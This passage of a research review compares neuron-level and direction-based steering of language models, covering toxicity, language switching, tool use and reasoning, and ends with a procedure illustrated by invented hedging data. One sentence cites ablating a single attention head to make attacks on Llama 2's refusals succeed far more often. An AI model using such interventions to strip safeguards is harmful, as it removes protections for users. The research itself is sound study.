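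But "full strength" means different things for the two methods. At full strength, CNA ablates neurons, which has a natural limit, while CAA adds a whole vector, which can be any length. At moderate strengths, CAA changed the behaviour about as much as CNA, and its text quality dropped sharply only above half strength. The MMLU result therefore shows that CNA is harder to overdo, but not how much less damage it does for the same change in behaviour.

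The type of edit matters as well. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, the company's own account of the method, reports that amplifying the selected neurons still makes the output worse, so choosing neurons instead of a direction is not enough to protect the output. Projecting a direction out of the residual stream would be a closer match for zeroing neurons, but Herring and colleagues did not test it.

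Scaling neurons could still be less disruptive in general, because it has little effect when their activations are near zero. If the selected neurons are mostly inactive during MMLU questions, CNA would hardly affect the answers, while an injected vector would still be added at full strength.

### Neuron methods differ greatly from one another

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, tried to limit damage directly. Their method scales every feed-forward neuron by its own factor:

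factor for neuron j = 1 + c × gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ)

Here g measures how much increasing the neuron's contribution promotes the desired words or suppresses the unwanted ones. F measures how much the same change disturbs the model's predictions on ordinary text, c sets the overall strength, and λ prevents extreme factors when F is very small. If two neurons have the same g but F + λ is 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the first changes ten times as much.

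On prompts that tend to draw toxic text from Qwen3-4B, this intervention cut the share of toxic outputs from 19.2% to 1.0% without lowering the average score on three ability tests. Fine-tuning cut the share to 4.5% and lowered the average score by 0.6 points. Wu and colleagues report a better trade-off than CAA for toxicity in both models they tested, and for false answers in Llama-3.1-8B. For false answers in Qwen3-4B, every method gave only a modest improvement.

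Neuron-level methods can also differ widely in how much they reduce a model's ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17.75% of answers were false without an intervention. H-Neurons, an earlier method that applies the same factor to every neuron in a selected set, reduced this to 0.25% but lowered ability by 17.4 points. *CANS* reduced it to 0.75% and lowered ability by only 0.06 points. How a researcher sets the strength of each neuron can therefore matter more than the choice between neurons and a direction.

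These figures may make *CANS* look somewhat better than it is. Wu and colleagues compared the steering methods at the setting where each had its largest effect, so a method that works well at moderate strength but fails at high strength looks poor. They also fitted the edit for false answers on examples from TruthfulQA, the benchmark they used to test it, so the result may be weaker on other kinds of question.

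### How do both compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

*AxBench* (2025) ranks a wider set of methods, although it did not originally include individual neurons. It tests whether a method can bring a given concept into a model's replies to unrelated requests. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the request and how fluent it is. The benchmark combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, so a reply that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the request gets zero.

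Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than simple alternatives such as difference-of-means vectors. This result is especially poor because the concepts tested were themselves descriptions of SAE features.

In a later paper, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and describe SAE features. They found that these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. The original low ranking of SAE features was therefore partly due to how they were selected.

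Ernst and colleagues added individual units to the comparison by running DSI on 500 concepts in each of two Gemma-2 models. When DSI used as many units as the residual stream has dimensions (2,304 or 3,584), it did about as well as recent methods that train a direction. This supports the suspicion that much of DSI's large lead over function vectors came from optimisation. With only 64 units, DSI still matched simpler steering vectors.

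Although DSI selected a small number of units for each concept, some of them were not specific to that concept. Among 150 concepts that DSI steered successfully in the larger model, using 256 units for each, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets. These shared units may help to bring any concept into a reply, so the units selected for a concept are not necessarily where the model stores it.

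In *CLaS-Bench*, which tests language control, both the vector and the neurons beat prompting on average, reversing part of the *AxBench* ranking. SAE features again did badly, scoring 42.3 points. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that this gap could come from the features, the languages in their training data or other parts of the procedure. Tuning may also have contributed, since the survey gives the selected SAE strength as 5, whereas Gurgurov and colleagues write that SAE steering worked best at 15.

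Prompting is also hard to beat when researchers count more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods in two Gemma-2 models and combined eleven kinds of damage into one score. No activation-steering method was better than prompting on both effectiveness and side effects. The methods' ranking changed from one kind of damage to another, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that an edit is harmless overall.

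### What would make a comparison fair?

Each of the four direct comparisons used the same model and measure of success for both kinds of intervention, but they did not always use the same operation or strength.

| Comparison | Edit to individual units | Edit along a direction | Choice of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLaS-Bench* | Raise some neurons and zero others | Add a vector | Best setting found for each |
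| Ernst and colleagues | Add a separate amount to each | Add a vector | Optimised for each unit, but only a choice of layer for the vector |
| Herring and colleagues | Set to zero | Add a vector | Same scale from 0 to 1, with different meanings |
| Wu and colleagues | Scale up or down | Add a vector | Setting with the largest effect for each |

*CLaS-Bench* comes closest to treating the two methods equally. It used 10 million tokens of text per language for both the vector and the neurons, and tried several settings of each. The operations were also more alike than they seem, because the vector is the target-language average minus the source-language average, so it pushes away from the original language as well as towards the new one. However, Gurgurov and colleagues appear to have chosen the settings on the same questions they used for the final scores, which favours whichever method has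 more settings to try.

The selected neurons also usually lie in many layers, while a vector is normally added at one. When Ernst and colleagues restricted DSI to a single layer, it still steered effectively with 64 or more units, but smaller sets worked much better when spread over several layers. A study that allows only ten neurons in one layer could therefore underestimate how well neuron-level steering works.

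Comparing the damage two interventions do at the same level of success is more informative than comparing them at equal strength settings, because the settings have no common unit. In a hypothetical example, zeroing some neurons reduces a behaviour by 60% and lowers accuracy by 1 point. A vector at full strength reduces the behaviour by 90% and lowers accuracy by 30 points, but at 40% strength it reduces the behaviour by 60% and lowers accuracy by 2 points. The vector seems 30 times as harmful at full strength, but when both interventions reduce the behaviour by 60%, it lowers accuracy by only 1 point more.

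Srivastav instead matched the interventions by how much they changed the residual stream. This is useful for comparing two directions, but it could disadvantage a vector compared with neurons if much of the vector's length has no effect on the behaviour.

A fair comparison also needs suitable controls for both methods. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which edits neurons and directions in a model that accepts images and text, uses unusually careful ones. One set of control neurons matches the selected neurons in number per layer, and another also matches their typical activation, to within 10% where possible. The controls for directions are random vectors of the same length. Each type of control uses 20 independent draws. These controls can show that a specific set of neurons or direction matters, but they don't put the two kinds of edit on a common scale.

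### Has anyone predicted the winner in advance?

No published study appears to have used a diagnostic to predict whether neurons or a direction would work better for a behaviour and then tested both. Liu and colleagues did not test the FFN/Skip thresholds on new cases. Liu's advance predictions for 15 neurons did not cover injected vectors, and he did not run a matched comparison between his single-neuron language switch and a vector.

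*CLaS-Bench* provides an informal check of Liu and colleagues' recommendation to use injection for language choice. The injected vector did better, but only by about 4 points, so a researcher following their advice would have dismissed a method that works nearly as well. This is not a true test, because nobody has published the ratio for language choice in Llama-3.1-8B.

In the DSI study, a small set of attention units worked better on average than a function vector for recalling facts such as capital cities. The rule doesn't cover attention units, and the failed ablations for factual recall would normally lead a researcher to choose a direction instead.

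## How many behaviours can these interventions reach?

Choosing between neurons and a direction only helps if one of them can change the behaviour. Ablation, amplification and direction injection worked for only three of the eight behaviours that Liu and colleagues tested on Qwen3-4B, although they call these methods "a complete toolkit" and say the FFN/Skip ratio predicts which to use. Ablation worked for refusal and sycophancy, and injection worked for language choice. Neither worked for factual recall, step-by-step reasoning, recognising maths problems or writing code.

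The eighth behaviour, calling a tool, has no injection result. According to the text, the researchers tried injection on all six behaviours that ablation had failed to change, but their table has a dash for tool use and the appendix describes tests of only the other five.

They also report no injection results for refusal or sycophancy, although other work suggests that injection can affect both. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which a difference-of-means vector strongly changed how often models refused, and injecting Lee's direction stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning correct answers when challenged.

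### Switching from English to Chinese

For language choice, Liu and colleagues used a direction d from the model's unembedding matrix that points from common English words to common Chinese characters. Each time the model generated a token, they added αd, where α sets the strength, to the residual stream at one layer and the last token position. They counted a reply as a switch to Chinese if it contained more than ten Chinese characters and was fluent and factually correct.

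Injection at layer 20 with strength 50 switched on the target behaviour for 99.1% of 580 prompts in Qwen3-4B. The rate was 99.0% in Qwen2.5-3B, with injection at layer 19.

In tests with 90 prompts per layer, injection produced garbage in layers 0 to 5, worked in layers 9 to 22 and did nothing from layer 24 onwards. Results were less reliable near the edges of the working range. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave a sentence that was half English and half Chinese with injection at layer 10, and an answer about Belgium with injection at layer 12. It answered correctly in fluent Chinese at layer 18, but in English as usual at layer 22.

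Strength mattered too. At layer 18, no replies switched below a strength of about 30, and nearly all did between 40 and 100.

Injecting the language direction also widened the refusal gap at strengths up to 30, but cut it by about half at a strength of 50. Liu and colleagues call strengths up to 30 "therapeutic" and advise caution where safety is critical, but a strength of 30 is too weak to switch the language reliably. They don't say how many harmful requests the model refused at strength 50, and in their ablation experiments the gap could shrink a lot while the model still refused.

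### Success in 3 of 19 models

Liu and colleagues tried the same switch in 19 models and propose three conditions for it to work. The model must have been trained to write in both languages, its FFN/Skip ratio must be between 0.3 and 1.1, and it must represent the choice of language linearly.

| Models | Range of ratios | Number tested | Number that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual, ratio between 0.3 and 1.1 | 0.43–1.03 | 4 | 3 |
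| Bilingual, ratio above 3 | 3.50–6.10 | 3 | 0 |
| Bilingual, ratio below 0.2 | 0.08–0.17 | 6 | 0 |
| Not bilingual | 0.12–0.54 | 6 | 0 |

Qwen3.5-2B is the exception in the first row. It is bilingual and has a ratio of 0.43, but it produced broken text. Liu and colleagues suggest that its built-in reasoning mode may be responsible. Using the third condition to explain the failure would be circular, because their evidence that a model represents language linearly is that injection works.

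If the ratio made no difference, all three successes among the 13 bilingual models would fall in the first row about 1.4% of the time. This suggests that the ratio matters, but the researchers chose the range after seeing the results. They also tested no bilingual models with ratios between 0.17 and 0.43 or between 1.03 and 3.50, so the range's limits of 0.3 and 1.1 are guesses.

The pattern also depends on which of the paper's conflicting ratios are right. This table uses 6.10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14 for Qwen3.5-4B, but other tables in the paper give 1.06 and 0.32. Those values would put both models in the first row, which would then have six models, only three of which switched. The chance of all three successes falling in that row would rise to 7%.

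Many of the failures may be due to the vector or its strength. Of the 16 unsuccessful models, 12 produced broken text, possibly because the vector was applied too strongly, and 4 showed no effect, possibly because it was applied too weakly. The magnitude of residual stream vectors differs between models, so a strength that suits one model may not suit another.

Other vectors have worked in models where this one failed. Srivastav's PCA direction usually switched Qwen3.5-2B from English to Chinese. The difference-of-means vectors in *CLaS-Bench* worked well on average across 32 languages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that Liu and colleagues list as a failure because it is not bilingual. The figure of 3 in 19 therefore shows how rarely this vector and procedure work, but it is only weak evidence of how many models people can steer towards another language.

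### Two conflicting rules

Liu and colleagues' advice on when to use injection contradicts their condition for when it works. They recommend injection when the ratio is below 0.2, but say that it works only when the ratio is between 0.3 and 1.1.

The recommendation fails on the 19 models. Eight of them have a ratio below 0.2, but injection didn't switch the language in any of those eight. The three models in which injection worked have ratios of 0.49, 0.57 and 1.03, for which the recommendation is to edit neurons.

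The rules can be reconciled only if the first uses a ratio for the behaviour and the second a ratio for the model. For Qwen3-4B, these would be the 0.20 in the table of behaviours and the 0.57 in the table of 19 models. However, 0.57 is also the model's ratio for refusal and sycophancy, and it is unclear why that should predict control over language. Even on this reading, 0.20 is not below 0.2. Calculating both ratios for all 19 models would show whether either is useful.

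### How strong are the negative results?

The evidence is much too weak to establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that maths, step-by-step reasoning, code and factual recall are nonlinear, and that no single direction can therefore control them.

The test injected a direction for each behaviour at every layer, but only at strengths up to 30. Language choice barely responds at that strength, so the test could have classified it as impossible to steer. A strength of 30 could also be a larger or smaller push for another behaviour, because the length of the direction vector d depends on the chosen tokens.

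A direction built from first tokens may also be the wrong kind of vector for these behaviours. In the maths test, injecting the direction changed openings such as "To find" to "To calculate" without changing how the model set out its solution. The vector promoted the words it was made from, but producing those words is only a small part of most of these behaviours.

The researchers therefore ran a second test with difference-of-means vectors, each made from 20 pairs of prompts. They tried 13 layers and four strengths, with 20 prompts for each combination, and judged from the first token of each reply whether the behaviour had appeared.

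| Behaviour | Before steering | Best result with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 10% | 10% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 20% |
| Writing code | 0% | 30% |
| Factual recall | 60% | 70% |

Only the maths test gave a clear null result. The scoring for the other three was unreliable. For example, repetitive nonsense could count as code, and any plausible opening could count as the start of a chain of reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat those tests using a language model as the judge.

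Even the maths result has a problem, because the pushes were probably too strong. The researchers multiplied each vector by 10, 30, 50 or 100 without first scaling it to length one. The vectors were about 700 times as long at the last layer as at the first, and many of the outputs broke down. Only the lowest strength in the early layers kept the output stable for all four behaviours, so few of the 52 combinations were a fair test.

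*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors built from different hidden states and found that success depended heavily on which states were used. The best states reflected what the model was about to do, and they didn't always occur where the target text appeared. One failed vector is therefore weak evidence that every other vector would fail.

### Tool use responds to a direction

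In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) report a result for the behaviour that Liu and colleagues gave no result for. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the same model, and gave it a search tool, a calculator and a tool for running Python code.

A few thousand questions were ranked by the probability that the model would begin its reply with the token that opens a tool call. The steering vector was the average residual stream for the highest-ranked questions minus the average for the lowest-ranked. Adding twice this vector at layer 22 made the model call a tool on 82% of questions, up from 7%. Subtracting twice the vector lowered the share to zero.

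The model still chose suitable tools. With steering, it used the search tool for all its calls on questions about obscure facts, and the calculator for 99% of its calls on arithmetic problems. When the searches were live, accuracy on the obscure facts rose from 29% to 56%, with the model making about 1.1 searches per question. The same procedure worked in four other models, raising the rate of tool calls to 100% in each, but some of the added calls in Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b named tools that didn't exist.

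These results also help explain the failures in Liu and colleagues' second test. Chen and colleagues multiplied their vector by between one and three before adding it, and some tool calls were already malformed at three. The lowest multiplier in the maths test was ten.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) shows why the first token can be a poor target. It steers a model from one tool to another by adding the difference between the two tools' average hidden states. At the last layer, this can change only the first token of the reply. If the model is about to call "get_weather" and the target is "get_news", both names start with "get", so the model writes the same first token and then finishes the original name. A direction made from first tokens can't separate these two behaviours.

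### Step-by-step reasoning responds to a sparse-autoencoder feature

The strongest counterexample to the claim about nonlinear behaviours comes from He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They looked for SAE features whose activity differed between prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning and prompts asking for a direct answer. They then steered with each feature separately on training questions and kept the ones that helped.

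The final intervention raised a feature's activation only once, at the first step of generation:

h after steering = h before steering + (new activation − old activation) × the feature's direction

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on a logic task from Big-Bench Hard.

| Method | GSM8K | Logic task | Average length on GSM8K (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
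| Prompt for a direct answer | 34.5% | 83.2% | 32 |
| The same, with a difference-of-means vector | 34.6% | 83.6% | 32 |
| The same, with an SAE feature | 60.0% | 88.4% | 141 |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 61.1% | 98.8% | 421 |

The difference-of-means vector failed in Qwen3-4B, as it had for Liu and colleagues, but the SAE feature made the model write out its reasoning. Steering with the SAE feature still injects a single direction, as the formula shows, provided that the other features keep their activations. Step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-4B therefore responds to a single direction, but that direction is hard to find. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the difference-of-means vector raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.5% to 68.4%, close to the 73.3% achieved with an SAE feature.

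The near tie between steering and prompting on GSM8K may be misleading. On a set of hard science questions, replies to the step-by-step prompt averaged 510 tokens with hardly any variation, which suggests that a length limit cut most of them off. If it also cut off some GSM8K replies, the prompt would have scored higher without the limit.

Making a model reason also may not make it reason better. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma-3-12B with three supposed reasoning features. None improved accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, or on the science questions, and two made it much worse. A study by He and colleagues likewise found little benefit from steering when the prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their features seem to start a behaviour the model is already capable of, which is what injection is supposed to do.

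### A direction that did no better than chance

Some behaviours have been hard to control even in more careful attempts. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to control the actions of an agent, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved around a small grid shown as text. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move, it reasoned about whether to go left, right, up or down.

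The researchers interrupted the reasoning, edited the residual stream at up to 12 of the most recent tokens, and made the model choose a move immediately. They also tried editing the reasoning text.

| Edit | Share of moves that changed to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with a move | 3.6% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| Replace a low-dimensional subspace with its values from another decision | 0% |
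| Replace the whole residual stream at these tokens, at the best layer | 20.8% |
| Add a sentence recommending a different move | 62.5–100% |

Added sentences worked least well when the model was already confident of its choice. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the move in only 9.6% of cases, so the recommendation caused most of the effect. The recommended move was always the model's second choice, which may have been easier to induce than the moves in the other tests.

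This is a better null result than the one for maths because it includes a random control and several kinds of edit, but it doesn't show that no direction controls the agent's moves. The researchers chose these tokens because a classifier could read from them how decided the model was, which is different from which move it preferred. The chain of reasoning was also typically about 1,500 tokens long, so the model could still read the unedited part. Okcu and colleagues note that they tested only certain layers and directions, and had no direction known to work in this model for comparison. Chen and colleagues' tool-call direction, which works in gpt-oss-20b, could now provide that comparison.

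### What the toolkit leaves out

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the parts of a model that researchers edit and how they edit them. It includes attention heads, SAE features and targeted weight changes, none of which are among Liu and colleagues' three interventions.

Attention heads are an obvious omission, since Liu and colleagues attribute routing circuits to attention. They cite Zhou and colleagues, who raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2's refusals from 4% to 64% by ablating one head, and they suggest combining the two approaches. Vectors can also be added to heads. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering a few heads changes a model's persona with less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream, where the contributions of many components mix.

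Interventions can also act on subspaces of several dimensions. *LocUS* (2026) steers only selected heads and, within each head, only a subspace related to the target concept, which is meant to keep unintended differences between the examples out of the intervention. Some information may need more than one dimension. For example, Shih and colleagues controlled the next step of a calculation by editing a 16-dimensional subspace. Barez and colleagues describe newer methods that follow curved paths through the space of activations or optimise a vector directly for the desired output. These are more flexible but usually take much more computation.

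Editing a model's weights may suit factual recall better than any of the three interventions. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT locate the feed-forward blocks involved in recalling a fact, then edit those blocks' weights to change what the model recalls. This allows a separate edit for each fact, whereas Liu and colleagues looked for one list of neurons or one direction that would affect recall in general.

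Choosing only between neurons and directions leaves out prompting, which is a simpler option. Asking Qwen3-4B to reason step by step raised its accuracy on GSM8K by 27 percentage points, while a difference-of-means vector had no effect. Prompting can also be combined with steering. Chen and colleagues got 58% accuracy on obscure facts when they combined their vector with a prompt that encouraged searching, slightly higher than the 56% they got with the vector alone.

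### Complete in what sense?

Perturbation probing produces a ranked list of neurons and the direction d. The three interventions use both, which seems to be what Liu and colleagues mean by "complete". A toolkit can be complete in this sense and still fail to change most behaviours.

Even in this narrow sense, the toolkit leaves out some uses of the neurons and the direction. A researcher could project d out of the residual stream, or hold the stream's component along d at a fixed value, as Chen and colleagues did with their tool-call direction. They could also add a fixed amount of one neuron's write direction, as Liu later did to switch the language in Qwen3-4B.

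The toolkit is clearly incomplete, but the score of three out of eight understates what steering can do. The total rises to five, counting the later version of Qwen3-4B, if "direction injection" includes vectors from any source, because tool use and step-by-step reasoning then qualify. The tests of the remaining three behaviours (maths, code and factual recall) were too weak to settle whether a single direction could control them.

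Neither score estimates the share of all behaviours that researchers can control. Liu and colleagues chose the eight behaviours themselves, and their method requires each one to be a choice between two kinds of first token. Many behaviours people care about, such as whether a long argument is sound or an agent finishes its task, don't take that form.

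## How should the choice be tested on a new behaviour?

No published diagnostic reliably picks the better intervention in advance, so anyone facing a new behaviour has to try both. A sensible procedure can combine methods from several studies, although nobody has tested the combination as a whole:

1. Define the outcome, and decide whether to remove or add the behaviour.
2. Run the cheap tests.
3. Try both interventions on a few prompts.
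4. Tune the strength, with a limit on side effects.
5. Compare the results with random edits.
6. Confirm them on new prompts.

Excessive hedging is a harmless example. Suppose a chatbot replies to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" with "It is generally considered to be". A researcher wants it to answer settled questions plainly but still express doubt when the answer is uncertain, such as who will win the next election. All the figures for this chatbot are invented.

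The researcher needs three separate sets of questions: one to find the neurons and compute the direction, one to tune the edits, and one to use only for the final test.

### Define the outcome

The researcher needs a rule for scoring hedging. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scores it from 0 to 4, counting phrases such as "it depends" but not filler that leaves the claim just as certain. The researcher could count a reply that scores 2 or more as hedged, then track how often the chatbot hedges on settled and uncertain questions. The rate on settled questions starts at 60% and should fall, while the rate on uncertain ones starts at 90% and should stay about the same.

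The result can depend on the scoring rule. When Liu and colleagues ablated 50 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B, they counted 12 of 14 replies as compliance in one experiment but only 3 of 520 in another. The two experiments used different prompts, and the larger one also had a separate category for replies that warned about harm without helping.

Multiple-choice scores can mislead too. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), reversing the answer labels cut the average steering effect from 4.94 standardised units to zero. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used multiple-choice questions to choose steering strengths, then had the models write freely. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 2.29 without steering, 2.77 with steering towards it and 1.35 with steering away. But steering in either direction slightly raised the score for hallucination (making things up), from 1.86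 to about 2.08. The researcher should therefore score hedging in written replies.

A language model can do the scoring if people check a sample. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that their automatic judge failed its calibration test, so they did not rely on it for their main conclusions about written replies.

Which edits make sense depends on whether the researcher wants to remove a behaviour or add one. To remove hedging, for example, the researcher can ablate neurons, project out a direction or push away from it. Ablation is a poor way to add a behaviour that the model never shows, unless something is suppressing that behaviour, so the researcher should try amplification and injection first.

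### Run the cheap tests

The easiest test is an instruction, such as "State settled facts without qualification." *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that prompting beat every steering method on *AxBench*, although the paper's own method did better than prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found prompting stronger for complex instructions. If the instruction cuts hedging on settled questions to 15% and leaves justified hedging alone, the researcher can stop. If it only cuts hedging on settled questions to 45%, the researcher goes on to test interventions.

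The researcher should measure the FFN/Skip ratio next, but only if the first token reveals the behaviour. Hedged and plain answers can both start with "Canberra", so the researcher should compare the logit gap with the scores for full replies. If the gap identifies only 65% of the hedged replies, the ratio is measuring something else and should not influence the choice. If the gap is accurate, a high ratio is a reason to try neurons first and a low ratio is a reason to try a direction first, but neither justifies skipping the other intervention.

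The researcher can calculate the direction's signal-to-noise ratio and d′ at each layer. If the values are low, the researcher can try other layers or match the hedged and plain examples more closely.

The difference-of-means vector is a better starting point than the direction from a probe. Sadeghi and Becker explain why with a simple approximation, which assumes that only the part of a push along the difference-of-means vector affects the behaviour:

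relative effect ≈ relative strength × cosine with the difference-of-means vector

The probe direction had to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as the other direction to disturb neutral text equally. Its cosine with the other direction was only 0.25 to 0.46, so at those strengths it should have at most about 0.7 times the effect.

### Try both on a few prompts

A pilot with 40 questions that have settled answers is enough to find large effects and broken text. It should test removal and addition on both the neurons and the direction: ablating the selected neurons, pushing their activations beyond zero, projecting out the hedging direction, and subtracting a multiple of it.

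Suppose the chatbot hedges on 24 of the 40 questions without an edit, 15 after neuron ablation and 12 after subtraction. Both edits are worth testing further, but a difference of three replies is far too small to show which is better.

If ablating 50 neurons doesn't change the behaviour, the researcher should try larger sets and another ranking method, because other neurons may carry the same signal. If subtracting the direction doesn't change it, they should try other layers and strengths. They can drop an intervention for this behaviour if it still fails.

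### Find a usable strength

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (June 2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues produced 1.42 million steered replies from three small models. They used 150 concepts, 50 prompts, and directions from either a difference of means or a probe. A language model labelled each reply as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. A successful reply had to express the concept and still answer the prompt coherently.

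Only 11% to 23% of replies were successful, depending on the model and method. These averages include every strength tested, so success at the best strength was higher. As strength increased, the success rate rose, then fell because more replies became incoherent. The best strength varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts, so failure at a single strength is weak evidence against a direction.

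The same number can also mean very different pushes. In two of the models, probe directions needed strengths about 20 times as high as difference-of-means vectors for a similar effect. Raj makes strengths easier to compare by dividing the length of the push by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer:

η = length of the added vector / average length of the residual stream

This is essentially the dose in coherence budgets that Liu used for single neurons, so it works for both pushing one neuron and injecting one direction. It doesn't work for ablating neurons across many layers, but there the researcher can vary the number of neurons instead.

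Here are the invented results for the chatbot on the tuning questions:

| Edit | Settled questions hedged | Uncertain questions hedged | Broken replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| Subtract direction, η = 0.05 | 49% | 89% | 0% |
| Subtract direction, η = 0.1 | 31% | 83% | 1% |
| Subtract direction, η = 0.2 | 15% | 54% | 6% |
| Subtract direction, η = 0.4 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Ablate 50 neurons | 56% | 90% | 0% |
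| Ablate 200 neurons | 33% | 85% | 0% |
| Ablate 1,000 neurons | 24% | 58% | 3% |

If the researcher requires at least 80% hedging on uncertain questions, the best settings are η = 0.1 for the direction and 200 neurons for the neuron-level intervention. These settings have similar effects, so neither intervention is clearly better yet. Comparing η = 0.2 with 200 neurons would have made the direction seem more powerful but more harmful.

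### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Testing many steering strengths takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the result from up to the first six tokens of a steered reply. The classifier compares the steered model's internal states at several layers with those of the unsteered model processing the same tokens. The first two tokens provided more than 75% of the useful information, according to the classifier's measure of importance.

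They scored the classifier by macro-F1. For each of the three labels, precision is the share of predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of replies with that label that the classifier finds. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = average of the three F1 scores

Macro-F1 weights every label equally, however rare. If 60% of replies are steered too weakly, a classifier that always predicts "too weak" is 60% accurate. But its F1 is 0.75 for that label and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 is only 0.25.

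The classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.7 on concepts it had not seen in training, and about 0.8 on familiar concepts with difference-of-means vectors. It correctly identified 87% to 93% of the replies that were too strongly steered, but misclassified 20% to 37% of successes as weak steering. It is therefore better at ruling out excessive strengths than at confirming success.

Even so, testing up to 20 strengths in the order it recommended found about 98% as many successes as testing all 45, using about 11% of the tokens. But training it took a huge set of labelled replies, so for a single behaviour such as hedging, testing a handful of strengths is simpler.

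### Limit the damage

An edit that fixes hedging may damage abilities the researcher didn't mean to change. Raj studied this trade-off in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering seven behaviours up or down with difference-of-means vectors. For each of the 56 combinations, he looked for the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the accuracy loss within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three tests of knowledge and common sense. To be cautious, he applied the limit to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. He calls the resulting trade-off a behaviour–capability frontier.

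He then held the settings fixed and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour held up well, averaging 12.5 points during tuning and 12.4 on new questions. Most failures came from the accuracy limit.

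Some of those failures may be statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose an edit changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question test but corrects as many as it makes wrong. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the edit would fail a one-point limit about half the time despite doing no net harm. Applying a limit this strict requires a test with more questions.

The limit also protects only the abilities it covers. With the three-point settings, accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems, which Raj had not used for tuning, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases, because each test had just 64 questions. Perplexity on ordinary text (higher is worse) rose by 6.6%.

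For the chatbot, the researcher should therefore add a test unrelated to hedging, such as maths. If the two edits reduce hedging equally, but the direction edit lowers the maths score by six points and the neuron edit lowers it by one, the neuron edit is the better choice.

### Compare with random edits

Each intervention needs a random control: the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, or a random vector of equal length at the same layer.

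Random vectors change the measured behaviour in some studies but not in all. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a behaviour close to hedging and found that random directions had no clear effect on how often the model declined to answer. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at high strengths, although the chosen direction had a much larger effect. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 20 random vectors and found that the chosen vector did not clearly stand out from them in several conditions.

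With N random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), which occurs when the real edit beats all of them. A researcher therefore needs at least 19 vectors to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01, or more when making several comparisons.

Vectors of equal length don't necessarily disturb a model equally, because models are more sensitive in some directions than in others. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted each vector until it changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. In Qwen3-14B, their vector against sycophancy had a larger effect than all 320 random vectors, but one random vector in 20 had more than half its effect. The same kind of matching could be used to compare neuron edits with directions.

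They also built vectors after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of examples. A quarter of these shuffled vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, so shuffling did not always remove the real direction. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8. If a shuffled vector has a larger effect than the real one, that is therefore a reason to check their cosine before rejecting the direction.

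Vectors for other tasks are another useful control, because Shih and colleagues found that they can work as well as the intended vector in Qwen2.5-7B.

If 20 random directions leave the chatbot hedging on 54% to 63% of settled questions, compared with 31% for the hedging direction, the result supports treating that direction as a hedging direction. If several random directions also reached 31%, the researcher should stop treating the direction that way and look for a weaker or more specific edit.

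### Detecting a failure and correcting it

A signal that reveals a problem may not help fix it. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied three failures in six models: calling a tool unnecessarily, failing to call a required one, and passing the wrong arguments.

One study trained failure detectors on the activations of the neurons that wrote most strongly to the residual stream. Detectors trained on randomly chosen neurons from the same layers performed almost equally well, with AUC differing by at most 0.011. Editing the neurons that the detector relied on most did no better than controls.

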